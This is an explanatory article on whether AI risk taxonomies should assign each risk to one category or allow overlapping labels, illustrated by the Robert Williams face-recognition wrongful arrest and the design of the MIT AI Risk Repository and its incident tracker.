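# Single-path or overlapping categories in AI risk taxonomies

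## What AI risk taxonomies sort, and the two designs in dispute

An AI risk taxonomy is a set of categories for sorting the ways in which artificial intelligence systems can fail or do harm. A broad heading such as "privacy and security" usually covers several narrower ones, which contain the individual risks. A risk is a possible harmful outcome of building or using an AI system, such as a chatbot leaking a patient's records or a hiring tool turning away qualified women. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a review that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) keeps up to date, counts 74 such taxonomies in its March 2026 edition.

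Evaluators, who test AI systems before or after release, use a taxonomy's categories as a list of things to write tests for. Editors of incident databases attach the categories to news reports so that readers can search and count them. Auditors can build a review around the categories, and regulators can use them to decide which rule should address which danger. Slattery and colleagues recommend uses like these for their own categories, though a recommendation is weaker evidence than a record of actual use. A newer use is to help companies set limits on risk. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to define the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and a company needs a list of risks before it can set a limit for each. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) provides such a list for industry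 and government.

Designers of AI risk taxonomies disagree about whether a risk can belong to more than one category. Some allow only one, so a coder (the person who assigns the categories) who sees three headings that fit must choose one. A single chain of headings then connects that category to the top of the scheme. These designers hope that anyone who finds a failure can follow the chain back to the cause, that one team will know the problem belongs to it, and that the category counts will add up to the total number of risks.

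Other designers put a risk under every heading that fits. They expect risks to combine and want the combinations to stay visible. They want a researcher who studies biased software and one who studies careless users to be able to find the same case, and they don't want a coder to have to discard a true description because another seemed slightly better.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

A wrongful arrest in Detroit shows that many descriptions can be true of a single event. The most detailed account is the *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union and the University of Michigan filed in federal court. It is one side's version, and the case ended in a settlement rather than a verdict. But Detroit's police chief at the time publicly conceded parts of it, including that the image was blurry and that the detective's work was "sloppy".

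On October 2, 2018, a man stole five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. The security camera filmed him from above in poor light, with the brim of a baseball cap shading his face. Five months later, a Detroit detective submitted a still from the video for a face-recognition search, which turns a face into a numerical code and looks for similar codes in a database of photographs. The Michigan State Police ran the search and returned a report naming Robert Williams, a Black man from the suburb of Farmington Hills. The software had matched the still to his expired driving licence. His current licence photo was also on file but did not come up as a likely match. The report gave no confidence score and no other candidates, and carried a warning in capitals that it was not a positive identification or probable cause for an arrest.

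Most of what followed was ordinary police work done badly. A second detective, Donald Bussa, showed a security contractor a six-photo lineup that included Williams. She had not been in the store. She had watched the same video as the police, and a detective had already told her about the face-recognition match. When she picked Williams, Bussa wrote a warrant request the same day without mentioning that she was not an eyewitness. According to the ACLU, Bussa never checked where Williams had been at the time of the theft (driving home from work, outside the city), and the sergeant who approved the request worked in timekeeping and had no investigative experience. Detroit had no policy on face recognition when the search took place.

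Officers arrested Williams in his driveway on January 9, 2020, in front of his wife and two small daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors dropped the charges on January 23. His lawyers report that he has since been diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder. He sued in April 2021 and settled on June 28, 2024 (ACLU, *Williams v. City of Detroit*). White's *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (Associated Press, 2024) reports that Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000. The city also agreed to change how its police use the technology, and the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) lists the new rules.

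At least six descriptions fit this event. The table lists each with the facts and the part of the settlement most directly relevant to it.

| Description | Cause or harm | What happened | What the settlement does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable output | Cause | The software matched a dark, blurry still to the wrong man | Police must record the quality of the submitted photo, and how many other photos of the same person failed to come up |
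| Unequal accuracy across groups | Cause, and arguably a harm as well | Williams is Black, and tests have found more false matches for Black faces | Officers must learn about the higher error rates |
| Police overreliance on the match | Cause | The match, and a lineup built on it, made up the whole case against him | Detectives need independent evidence before they seek a warrant |
| Weak oversight | Cause | No policy existed at the time of the search, and an inexperienced supervisor approved the warrant request | Two supervisors must sign off, the police must audit cases back to 2017, and a federal court can enforce the terms for four years |
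| Loss of liberty | Harm | Williams spent about 30 hours in custody | The city pays him |
| Distress | Harm | He has a diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder, and his daughters cried at the sight of the family portrait | The city pays him |

The settlement divides the same way as the second column. Every policy change addresses a cause, in the hope of preventing another arrest like Williams's, while the money compensates him for harm already done.

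Unequal accuracy is hard to place in the table because Williams's lawyers treat it both as one reason the match went wrong and as an injury in its own right. They argue that he lives with a greater fear of arrest because of his race, whether or not the software ever picks him again. It is also the hardest of the four causes to establish from this one case, because it is a property of a system over thousands of searches, and a still this poor might have produced a false match for a man of any race. ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation's Strongest Police Department Policy* counts three known wrongful arrests in which Detroit police relied on face recognition, all of Black people. Those arrests are only suggestive, because Detroit was using the technology almost exclusively on Black people in 2020, according to police statistics cited in a Vice report on file in the AI Incident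 Database's *Incident 74*, a public record of the Williams case. With that pattern of use, even software with no racial gap would be expected to produce about three Black victims out of three. Large tests provide better evidence, and they do show a gap.

### Causes, harms and the lists that mix them

The following definitions distinguish the rows of that table. A harm is damage that people, property, institutions or the environment have suffered, such as the 30 hours in custody. An incident is a recorded event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, whether or not it ever does, such as a police force running face searches with no minimum standard for the photo. A source of failure is the condition, decision or defect that led to a harmful outcome. It is often the same thing as the hazard, identified after the event. A failure mode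 is the way a system goes wrong, as distinct from the cause and the resulting harm. In Detroit, the failure mode was a false match, and the sources of failure included the bad still image and the missing policy.

Editors who apply these distinctions can still leave the cause of an incident unclear. OECD's *Faulty AI Facial Recognition Leads to Wrongful Arrest in Detroit* (2025), an entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, covers a later lawsuit by a woman who says that Detroit police arrested her after a false match. The police deny it. The entry separates the harm (emotional distress and a violation of rights) from its cause, and counts the event as an incident. But it describes the cause as the system's "malfunction or misuse", so readers can't tell whether the right response is to call the vendor or retrain the detectives.

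Many published lists don't separate risks from harms, and *Risks vs. Harms* (Pownall and Kanayama, 2025) collects examples. Charlie Pownall has a stake in the matter because he runs AIAAIC, which records AI incidents and has proposed its own taxonomy of harms, but the examples are hard to dismiss. A Microsoft taxonomy lists "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm, although an inadequate fail-safe hurts nobody until something else goes wrong. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, in a 2023 paper on large-scale risks to society, list security breaches alongside monetary loss and reputational damage. Google DeepMind researchers used "risk" and "harm" interchangeably in a paper on language models. Pownall and Kanayama also blur the distinction slightly when they define risks as negative impacts that "will occur", even though a risk may never occur.

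Raman and colleagues list eight entries, which they say are "not mutually exclusive", since someone could use a highly autonomous model to help with a cyber attack. The entries also differ in kind. Model autonomy is something a system is capable of, deception is a way it behaves, and socioeconomic disruption is a result. Slattery and colleagues describe their subject categories as covering "hazards and harms", and they put governance failure and environmental harm under one heading. They met the same problem in other people's work, and set aside 87 of the 1,725 entries they had collected because these did not fit their definition of a risk. One read "Governance - Regulation", with no explanation of how regulation could be dangerous.

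If one list contains both "overreliance" and "loss of liberty", the Williams case fits both, and a coder under a one-place rule has to choose between why it happened and what it did to him. That choice is unnecessary, because the two labels answer different questions and a database can record both answers. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* does something close to this by offering separate schemes for harms, for the technical and procedural factors behind an incident, and for risks. If more lists did the same, some of the overlap that people argue about would probably disappear, but not all of it. Unreliable output, overreliance and weak oversight are all causes, all three were present in Detroit, and clearer vocabulary would not reduce them to one. A New York Times article in the AI Incident Database attributes the case to flawed technology combined with poor police work, a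 combination that is hard to record under a one-place rule.

### What hangs on the choice

The category determines who has to act. If a coder files the arrest under unequal accuracy, the company that sells the software or the official who buys it has to respond. Overreliance is the responsibility of whoever trains detectives, and weak oversight that of the department's commanders. Under a one-place rule, only one of these parties is responsible for the case, whereas all of them are if the rule allows several labels. Whether they then act together or each wait for the others depends on how they are managed.

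The choice of category also affects how a system is tested. An evaluator who starts from unequal accuracy will compare rates of false matches between groups. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology did this and found that false positives differed by a factor of 100 between people from different countries. But as Williams's lawyers point out, its test used high-quality photographs and no surveillance video. A product could do well on a test like that and still return the wrong man from a dark still of a face under a cap. An evaluator who starts from overreliance would need to include people in the experiment, for example by giving detectives a wrong lead and counting how many go on to ask for a warrant.

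Then there are the statistics. The record of Incident 74 contains labels from more than one scheme. Under an early one from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, the case has two types of failure: the system did not do what its designers or operators intended, and they could not adequately monitor or control it. Under the MIT categories an automatic classifier gave it one narrow heading, "Unequal performance across groups", and named AI as the main cause. The MIT scheme has a separate heading for overreliance, which the record does not show. A researcher who counts cases of overreliance by that field will therefore miss one of the best-documented examples there is, and a researcher who counts cases of unequal performance will pick it up on the strength of the cause that is hardest to prove. (Some errors have nothing to do with either rule. The same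 record rates the system's autonomy as "High", which by the scheme's own definition means that no human took part in carrying out the action. A detective, a contractor, a sergeant, a prosecutor and a magistrate all took part.)

The effect extends beyond single records to comparisons between sets of them. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks that developers mention in their models' documentation with the risks that researchers write about and with real incidents. It concludes that developers and researchers both pay too little attention to fraud and manipulation. The comparison uses the share of items in each category. The language model GPT-4o chose the most suitable category for each developer risk and incident, while the researchers' risks kept the labels that human coders had already assigned. When the team checked GPT-4o against those human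 labels, they found items on which both seemed right. One entry warned that AI-generated content can spread false information, discrimination and privacy leaks. The human coders had filed it under discrimination and toxicity, and GPT-4o chose misinformation. The same sentence could therefore have been counted under different categories depending on whether a researcher or a developer wrote it.

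## What "mutually exclusive" can mean

GPT-4o and the human coders each gave that sentence a single category, but they chose different ones because it fits the definitions of both misinformation and discrimination. A taxonomy can therefore have a strict rule that coders choose only one category and still have definitions that overlap. People use "mutually exclusive" for this rule, for the definitions and for two other properties of a taxonomy, so a designer whose taxonomy has one of the four properties can easily assume that it has the others.

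### Four separate claims

In the table below, X stands for the items to classify (risks or incidents) and C for the categories. A facet is a question with its own set of answers that a coder asks about every item, such as who caused it.

| Claim | In plain words | Formally |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint definitions | Nothing could fit two categories at the same level | E(a) ∩ E(b) = ∅ for any two categories a and b at one level, where E(a) is the set of all possible items that fit a |
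| One label per item | The coder picks one category, even if several fit | A function f: X → C |
| One parent per category | Each category sits directly under one broader category | A function p that takes each category below the top to the one above it |
| One value per facet | Each item gets one answer to each question | One function per question, f₁: X → V₁, f₂: X → V₂ and so on, where V₁ is the set of answers to the first question |

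A function gives exactly one output for every input. A relation is any list of pairs, so one input can have several outputs. Single-label coding is a function from items to categories, because every item appears in only one pair. A multi-label database stores a relation, so it can contain both (Williams, overreliance) and (Williams, weak oversight). Similarly, if a category can have several parents, the links between categories form a relation, and the result is a polyhierarchy, like the one behind ICD-11, the World Health Organization's current classification of diseases.

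Categories are disjoint if their definitions allow no item to belong to more than one, regardless of how coders apply them. If the definitions also cover every item, the categories form a partition, which is probably what most people picture when they hear "mutually exclusive".

### How the claims come apart

Coders may assign several labels even when the categories are defined as disjoint. If a form asks whether the victim was a child or an adult, a coder who can't tell from the news report might tick both boxes to record the doubt. More importantly, categories that are disjoint for one kind of item can overlap for another. No single cause is both a false match and a missing policy, so a list of causes can be disjoint. But the arrest of Robert Williams had both causes, so the same list overlaps when it is used to sort whole incidents. A claim that categories are mutually exclusive therefore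 means little unless the designer says what they sort.

Categories can also overlap in a hierarchy where each category has only one parent. If each of the six descriptions of the Williams case goes under either "causes" or "harms", each has exactly one parent, but a coder could still give the case all six labels. Conversely, if "overreliance" sits under both "human error" and "policing", a coder can give the case that label alone, and the case will still have two chains of headings above it.

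Facets don't need a hierarchy. An incident can be labeled "caused by AI", "accidental" and "after release" at once, because each label belongs to a different facet. Mutual exclusivity only rules out two labels from the same facet.

The claims aren't fully independent, though. If a parent's definition covers everything its children cover, a child with two parents contains only items that fit both. So if definitions are disjoint at every level, a non-empty category can have only one parent. A designer who wants categories to have several parents can require disjoint definitions only at the lowest level.

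A good test for redundant categories can miss overlapping ones. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) sorts 66 types of harm into three tiers, and names mutual exclusivity and "orthogonality" as separate aims. It counts a category as orthogonal if removing it would leave some harms that the remaining categories could not express. "Harms to children" and "harms to patients" would both pass this test, because each covers some harms the other doesn't, but harm to a sick child fits both.

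Some datasets have categories that are mutually exclusive in some fields but not in others. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents from news reports, gives each incident one of four risk levels from the European Union's AI Act, one of eight causal types, and one or more subject tags.

### What makes a hierarchy a tree

A hierarchy is a true tree if every category c below the top has exactly one parent category, p(c), and every chain of parents ends at the same top heading. If the coder also gives each item x exactly one label, f(x), then the item has only one path, which runs from f(x) to p(f(x)) and so on to the top. This is the usual way to satisfy the single-path rule, which requires each risk to have exactly one chain of categories above it.

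There is a weaker condition that looks similar, under which only the lowest-level item determines its full path. It can hold on its own when a database stores the whole path with each item, as in this made-up example:

| Risk | Middle category | Top heading |
|---|---|---|
| A detective treats a face match as proof | Overreliance | Policing |
| A doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis from an AI system | Overreliance | Medicine |

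Each risk has one path, but "overreliance" has two parents. Anyone who starts from a row can still read off its headings, and the counts at each level still add up to the number of risks. But a reader who finds "40 cases of overreliance" in a summary can't tell which top heading each case belongs to. And if the database stores only the links between categories, even the weaker condition fails, because both risks would have both paths above "overreliance".

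A designer can repair this by splitting the category into "overreliance in policing" and "overreliance in medicine". That restores the tree but makes overreliance harder to study as one thing. Hierarchical numbering also limits each category to one parent. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* gives every harm a hierarchical identifier, so a harm numbered 2.3.1 has only 2.3 as its parent. The numbering doesn't determine whether a case that fits 2.3.1 also fits 2.3.2.

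### How many codes each scheme allows

With 24 categories, roughly the size of the MIT subject list, single-label coding allows 24 outcomes. Under multi-label coding, each category either applies or doesn't, so there are 2^24 = 16,777,216 combinations, or 16,777,215 without the empty one. Limiting each item to three labels still allows 2,324 combinations (24 single labels, 276 pairs and 2,024 triples).

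A coder could classify each harm by three facets with three answers each: who caused it (AI, a human, other), whether it was deliberate (yes, no, unclear), and when it arose (before release, after release, unclear). These facets allow 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 outcomes, although the coder has only nine answers to learn. *RiskNet* leaves out the third answer to each question, so it has eight causal types. Adding the three facets to a single label from the list of 24 would give 24 × 27 = 648 outcomes.

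These figures measure capacity, and a larger number isn't necessarily more informative. There are more facet codes (27) than categories (24), yet no facet code distinguishes a privacy leak from a fraud. The extra capacity of a multi-label scheme lets it record combinations. Researchers can count how often any of the 276 possible pairs of categories occur together, such as overreliance and weak oversight, which they can't do when each item has only one label.

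The main drawbacks of overlapping categories are extra labour and thin data. A coder has to make 24 yes-or-no judgments about each item, any of which can be wrong, instead of one choice. Most combinations of labels will also stay empty. Even if each of the roughly 1,700 entries that the MIT review collected had a different combination, they would use only about one in 10,000 of those possible. That is enough material to compare pairs of categories, but not complete combinations.

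Whether allowing multiple labels is worthwhile depends on how the categories are defined. If they are disjoint, only 24 of the 16.8 million possible label combinations can be correct, and the rest only add ways to make errors. If they overlap, a coder limited to one label has to leave out others that also apply.

The Williams case shows both effects on a smaller scale. In the next table, the six descriptions from the previous section are the categories, and a hypothetical coder who may choose only one picks overreliance.

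| Rule | Code for the arrest | Possible codes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label | Overreliance | 6 | Five other true descriptions |
| One label, one parent | Causes → overreliance | 6 | The same five, though the path is clear |
| One label, several parents | Human error → overreliance, and policing → overreliance | 6 | The same five, and there are two paths |
| Several labels | All six | 63 | Any sign of which description mattered most |
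| Three facets, one value each | AI or a human, not deliberate, after release | 27 | The harm, and one of the two parties at fault |

The facet row is hard to fill in. The software returned the wrong man and the detectives built a case on him, so "who caused it?" has two good answers, but the coder may give only one. Choosing "Other" would group this joint failure with every case that fits neither answer, and RiskNet's version has no "Other". Allowing several values on each facet would solve the problem but raise the number of codes from 27 to 343. Coding each cause separately would also solve it, since each question would have one answer if the false match were coded "AI" and the lineup "a human".

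### The ideal classification and the working ones

The best-known version of the ideal comes from management consulting. Barbara Minto worked at McKinsey from 1963 to 1973, where she edited other consultants' reports and found that they jumbled findings and conclusions. She taught them to arrange their ideas in a pyramid, with each point summarising the ones below it. The ideas in a group had to be of the same logical kind, and they had to be mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive (MECE), with no overlaps or gaps. In McKinsey's *Barbara Minto MECE I invented it*, she credits the principle to Aristotle and claims only the abbreviation and its application to groups of ideas.

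MECE suits writers because they can revise their ideas until they stop overlapping. The editor of an incident database can't change the facts of the Detroit incident, so Minto's success with consultants is weak evidence that incidents will divide as neatly. Her requirement that a group's members be of the same kind may be more useful for risk taxonomies. The mixed list by Raman and colleagues fails that requirement, whether or not its items overlap.

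S. R. Ranganathan, an Indian librarian, had a different answer to overlap several decades earlier. He thought that schemes with one fixed list of subjects, such as the Dewey Decimal Classification, were too limited, because a book can concern more than one subject. His Colon Classification, first published in 1933, builds a book's code from five facets: personality (the main subject), matter, energy (a process or activity), space and time. For a study of X-ray treatment for tuberculosis of the lungs, done in India in 1950, the code starts with medicine. The librarian then adds codes for the lungs, tuberculosis, treatment, X-rays, research, India and the date, separated by punctuation marks, so there is no need to choose between lungs and India as the book's subject.

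In *Prolegomena to Library Classification* (1937), Ranganathan still required the classes in any one array, meaning a set of alternatives at the same level, to exclude each other and together cover everything, but he let the sets combine freely. For AI risks, this separates causes from harms, but it helps less with an event that has several causes. Designers also have to decide which facet a concept belongs to, and unequal accuracy would again be hard to place.

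Bowker and Star, in *Sorting Things Out*, a 1999 book about how people build and use classifications, set out what an ideal one would look like. It would follow consistent principles, its categories would be mutually exclusive, and it would cover everything in its area. None of the working systems they looked at met all of these requirements, and they "doubt that any ever could". Librarians who follow the Library of Congress scheme also keep rare or expensive books in a locked room, which adds a second principle of arrangement that the catalogue doesn't show. Officials may keep quiet about a new species if it turns up on a valuable building site. Their example of tidy categories is a family genealogy, in which every child has one mother and one father, until surrogacy or a DNA test complicates matters. (Even the tidy version isn't a tree in the formal sense, since every child has two parents.)

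Those examples suggest that an AI risk taxonomy will also fall short of the ideal. Designers may still have reason to aim for it, because some systems presumably come closer than others. Bowker and Star's main explanation for why exclusivity fails is that people disagree or are ambivalent about whether something belongs in a category, as doctors do with controversial diseases. An item that plainly fits two categories is a different problem.

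The overlap in the Williams case doesn't come from vague category boundaries, which are a separate problem. *Natural categories* (1978) reports a psychology experiment in which 30 college students judged, in two sessions, whether 540 items belonged to particular categories. They agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't, but they disagreed with each other about bookends, and often changed their own answers between sessions. The boundary of "furniture" is vague, and the boundary of "overreliance" may be too. A sharper definition might settle doubtful cases, such as an officer who only partly checks a match.

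### Whether real kinds overlap

Some philosophers of science have defended a much stronger idea, that genuine kinds never overlap unless one contains the other. The kind "mammal", for example, contains all dogs, while "dog" and "cat" share no members. Thomas Kuhn called this the no-overlap principle, and McDonough (2003), in *A Rosa Multiflora by Any Other Name*, quotes his late statement of it.

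This principle is enough to produce a tree, or several separate trees. If a kind has members, all the broader kinds that contain it share those members, so under the principle those broader kinds must be nested one inside another. The smallest of them is then the kind's only possible parent.

Kuhn used the principle to explain why scientists with rival theories can't fully translate each other's terms. He thought that knowing a kind means knowing what to expect of its members, so a creature that belonged to two competing kinds would raise contradictory expectations. Many AI risk categories overlap without creating such contradictions. Calling a risk "unreliable output" suggests that better software would help, and calling it "overreliance" suggests that better training would. Both can be true, and Detroit's settlement addresses both. But "deliberate" and "accidental" do contradict each other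 when they describe the same act by the same person. Kuhn's argument therefore supports exclusive answers to some questions about a risk, but not a single category for the whole risk.

The principle is hard to state exactly. Ian Hacking, a philosopher who tried to make Kuhn's idea precise, defined a taxonomy as a set of kinds with one head, under which all the others fall. This definition allows a kind to have two parents, as long as both fall under the same head. McDonough reads into it the further condition that, of any two kinds under one head, one must contain the other. As worded, that would keep mammals and reptiles out of the same tree, since neither contains the other. The condition should apply only to kinds that share members.

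Khalidi (1998), in *Natural Kinds and Crosscutting Categories*, argues that the principle is false of science as a whole. Fleas are both parasites and insects. Tapeworms are parasites but not insects, and flies are insects but mostly not parasites, so neither category contains the other. Hacking had considered a similar counterexample, "poison", which includes arsenic, a mineral, and hemlock, a plant. He replied that poisons have little in common beyond their power to kill, so "poison" isn't a real kind. Khalidi answers that this defence doesn't work for parasites, because biologists have discovered general facts about them that aren't part of the definition, such as that particular triggers start each stage of a parasite's development in its host.

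In Khalidi's view, zoologists and parasitologists are not rivals, because zoologists who use the standard classification are interested in how organisms descend from one another, while parasitologists are interested in how some organisms live off others. But he grants that a self-contained system, such as the zoologists' one, can be free of overlap. McDonough goes further and gives an example of overlap within one science. Chemists sort the elements in the periodic table into metals, semimetals and nonmetals, and also into columns such as the halogens, and the two divisions cut across each other. Later work in logic has reduced the disagreement a little. Belastegui, in *Natural Kind Semantics for a Classical Essentialist Theory of Kinds*, works out the conditions under which kinds form a hierarchy and uses them to explain how the counterexamples arise.

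The argument about fleas bears on AI risk categories even if those categories are human inventions. Khalidi argues in *Natural Categories and Human Kinds* that the social sciences can have natural kinds too, but the point about risk taxonomies doesn't depend on that. A designer who invents the categories can make them disjoint, and Khalidi's argument gives no reason not to, provided that the scheme serves one interest. But it does remove one bad reason for insisting on a partition, the belief that overlap proves a category is unreal or badly made.

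His picture of separate schemes that cut across each other fits AI risks fairly well. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) compares the MIT subject list with a taxonomy of AI harms derived from Reddit comments. The MIT list has separate headings for attacks on AI systems and dangerous AI capabilities, but both partly match the same two Reddit categories, cybersecurity vulnerabilities and AI-assisted malware. The MIT heading for attacks also covers prompt injection (hidden or hostile instructions to a model), and the heading for dangerous capabilities also covers political disinformation. Anyone using both lists would have overlapping labels, even if each list were a perfect partition.

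Not every extra label is worth adding. Khalidi warns that appealing to different interests can't justify a poor category, because we still expect a category to have clear criteria and to help explain something. "Governance - Regulation", one of the entries that Slattery and colleagues set aside, would meet neither expectation, no matter how many other labels a coder used with it.

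## How existing AI risk databases classify

Slattery and colleagues set that entry aside and built the MIT AI Risk Repository to organize more than 1,600 others. They took these from 74 published frameworks and kept close to the original wording. The Repository has two taxonomies, which treat overlap in opposite ways. Other projects have since adopted its categories, sometimes with different rules for applying them, so the Repository helps show how much the classification of risks depends on the categories and how much on the rules.

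### Two taxonomies for one list of risks

The team found two kinds of framework in the literature. Some described how, when or why AI becomes dangerous without discussing particular dangers. Others listed dangers, such as privacy leaks or new weapons, without exploring their causes. Neither kind could incorporate the other, so the team made one taxonomy of each kind and applied both to the whole list. They started each taxonomy from a published scheme, coded a batch of risks with it, changed the categories where risks didn't fit, and repeated this until every relevant risk fit.

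The Causal Taxonomy began as a 2016 scheme by Roman Yampolskiy, who sorted dangerous AI systems by when they became dangerous and whether the cause was inside or outside the system. After three rounds of changes, it consisted of the three facets from the previous section, under the names entity, intent and timing. A risk is intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and its timing is either before or after deployment.

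Coders give exactly one answer to each question, and the third answer is always "Other". A risk that fits two answers to the same question, for example because it arises both before and after deployment, goes under "Other". The taxonomy needs this third answer to keep its answers mutually exclusive, because a risk can have both human and AI causes.

The Domain Taxonomy sorts the same risks by subject. It started from six areas of risk that Weidinger and colleagues drew up for language models in 2022. The risks that most often didn't fit those areas were failures and limitations of AI systems, security weaknesses, and competition or poor governance. The final version has seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and AI system safety,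 failures and limitations.

Slattery and colleagues say that the domains are not mutually exclusive and that many risks span several. Yet their coders put each risk only in the "single most relevant category". Anyone who downloads the database and sees one domain beside each risk could easily assume, wrongly, that the domains are defined not to overlap.

The subdomains overlap in several places. Two neighbouring subdomains, on the centralization of power and on the quality of employment, both include rising inequality. The description of overreliance includes malicious actors who exploit people's trust, which overlaps with the separate subdomain for manipulation under malicious actors. The subdomain for dangerous capabilities covers mass harm caused by malicious people, a system with its own goals, or a malfunction, and each of these causes also has a place elsewhere in the list.

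The designers' own example is AI-generated disinformation, which belongs under both misinformation and malicious actors. The two headings overlap because one is about a kind of content and the other is about a kind of person. The subdomains partly fix this, since "False or misleading information" covers only what AI systems spread inadvertently. But a deliberate campaign that fills a country's news with fabricated stories would still fit both "Pollution of information ecosystem" and "Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale". The Causal Taxonomy already records whether a risk is intentional. If the domains had left intent out, they could have had one heading for false information, and the campaign would have needed only one domain. No heading would then gather all malicious use in one place, but a search for risks classified as "human" and "intentional" would find most of it.

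The "most relevant" rule also leaves much to the coder's judgment. In a disinformation campaign, for example, a regulator may consider the perpetrator most relevant, while a newspaper editor may care more about the falsehoods. The coders tried to limit this discretion by classifying each risk as its source presented it, without inferring anything the source left out. One person coded each risk and consulted the team when necessary.

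The entries also overlap, and they would even if the database's categories formed a perfect partition. Many frameworks have broad categories with narrower ones inside them, and the 1,725 entries include both levels. For example, "Privacy risks" and "Compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information" are separate entries. The entries also come from 74 documents that describe many of the same risks, so the number of different risks must be much smaller than 1,725.

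### What "Other" contains

Coders could answer the causal questions for 1,480 of the 1,725 entries (86%). Of the rest, 136 contained too little information and 87 did not describe a risk. The other 22 presumably could not be coded for other reasons that Slattery and colleagues mention, such as being too broad (for example, "damage to political and economic institutions"). The coders assigned a domain to slightly more entries, 1,506 (87%).

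By entity, 42% of the coded risks were attributed to AI systems, 38% to humans and 21% to "Other" (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). By timing, 62% were classed as arising after deployment, 13% as arising before it and 25% as "Other". By intent, 35% were classed as intentional, 35% as unintentional and about 30% as neither.

The 21% under "Other" includes risks with both a human and a machine cause, but also risks whose cause was ambiguous or not given in the source, so it doesn't measure how often exclusive categories fail. The 25% for timing mixes cases in the same way. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page, which explains how that database uses the taxonomy, gives one example of overlapping timing and one of unstated timing, both classified as "Other". Generative models need a lot of electricity both before and after release, so their energy use fits both timing categories.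 "Resilience against adversarial attacks and distribution shift" doesn't indicate when anything happens.

Slattery and colleagues do not break down the 21%. They remark that the frameworks rarely discussed interactions between people and AI systems explicitly, which suggests that vague descriptions make up most of it. The coding can also undercount joint causes. If a framework listed only one of a risk's two causes, the coders would have recorded only that one, since they were instructed to follow the author. The true share of risks with joint causes could therefore be lower or higher than 21%.

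The "Other" category makes the results harder to act on. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address risks attributed to humans through training requirements and those attributed to AI systems through technical standards. This is sensible for risks with one cause, but Robert Williams's arrest called for both remedies. A regulator who used only the "human" and "AI" lists would miss the risks that people and software produce together, which the coders filed under "Other".

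### One risk label and thirteen harm ratings

The MIT AI Incident Tracker applies the same categories to real events, using a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, it now covers 1,600 incidents.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's AI Incident Tracker gives each incident only one risk subdomain. The initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a trial in which eight language models classified ten incidents and had to choose a single category within each taxonomy: one domain and one subdomain, one answer to each of the three causal questions, and one of the risk levels in the EU's AI Act. The arrest of Robert Williams fits at least four subdomains (unequal performance across groups, overreliance, governance failure and lack of robustness), so a classifier following this rule has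 to drop at least three.

The AI Incident Database has an earlier set of these labels, and their totals are consistent with a single-label rule. The entity labels add up to 988 incidents (699 for AI, 281 for humans and 8 for "Other"), as do the labels for intent and for timing. The five largest domains account for 948 incidents. The other 40 are split between socioeconomic and environmental harm and human-computer interaction, which includes overreliance. Perhaps few overreliance cases reach the news, or perhaps the classifier usually found another domain more relevant, as it did with Williams, but the counts don't show which.

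In the AI Incident Database, under 1% of incidents are classified as "Other" on entity, compared with 21% of the risks in the Repository. A news report about a particular event usually has more detail than a line in a framework, so fewer cases are vague. The database also defines entity as the "main cause", which encourages the classifier to choose either the person or the AI even when both contributed. In the Williams case, the classifier chose "AI". Although both projects use the same three answers, a joint failure can be "Other" in one and "AI" in the other, depending on how the coder reads the question. The low share of "Other" therefore doesn't mean that people and machines seldom fail together.

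Harms follow a different rule. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how Mylius built the original tool and why it needed more than risk categories. The Domain Taxonomy has no specific heading for death, injury, financial loss or property damage, which are among the first things a policymaker would want to know about an incident. A fatal crash caused by a car's faulty vision system would probably go under "Lack of capability or robustness", and so would a crash that only scratched a fence.

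Mylius added a separate scale for the severity of harm. The model first summarises the reports on an incident, lists the harms and assigns the risk categories. It then rates the severity of each harm using only the structured list of harms, because Mylius had found that commentary in the news reports was causing misclassifications.

The scale in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* began with ten types of harm and now has 13, each with five levels from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic". The newest three are psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to what people know or believe) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Each incident gets a rating in every category, so one incident can count as severe in several, and the counts for different harms overlap. Williams's case, for example, would get ratings for both his loss of liberty and his distress.

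Rating each type of harm separately solves the problem of choosing between harms, but the "negligible" rating doesn't distinguish slight harm from no reported harm. Because the scale rates one incident at a time, it also misses harms that build up over many events, such as the gradual displacement of workers. For users who need one figure per incident, the MIT AI Risk Initiative offers a chart based on the highest rating in any category. Users don't have to decide which harm matters most, but the chart treats an incident with one severe harm the same as an incident with five. Users can also filter the charts by several fields at once, for example to see how many cases of severe physical harm were intentional.

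The MIT AI Risk Initiative allows each incident a single label but drops that rule when it applies the same categories to laws and policies. It used a language model to rate about 1,000 governance documents, mostly from the United States, on how well each covers every subdomain. A bill that deals with privacy, security and transparency counts under all three. A designer can evidently choose the categories first and decide later how many labels to allow.

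### A separate question for each kind of harm

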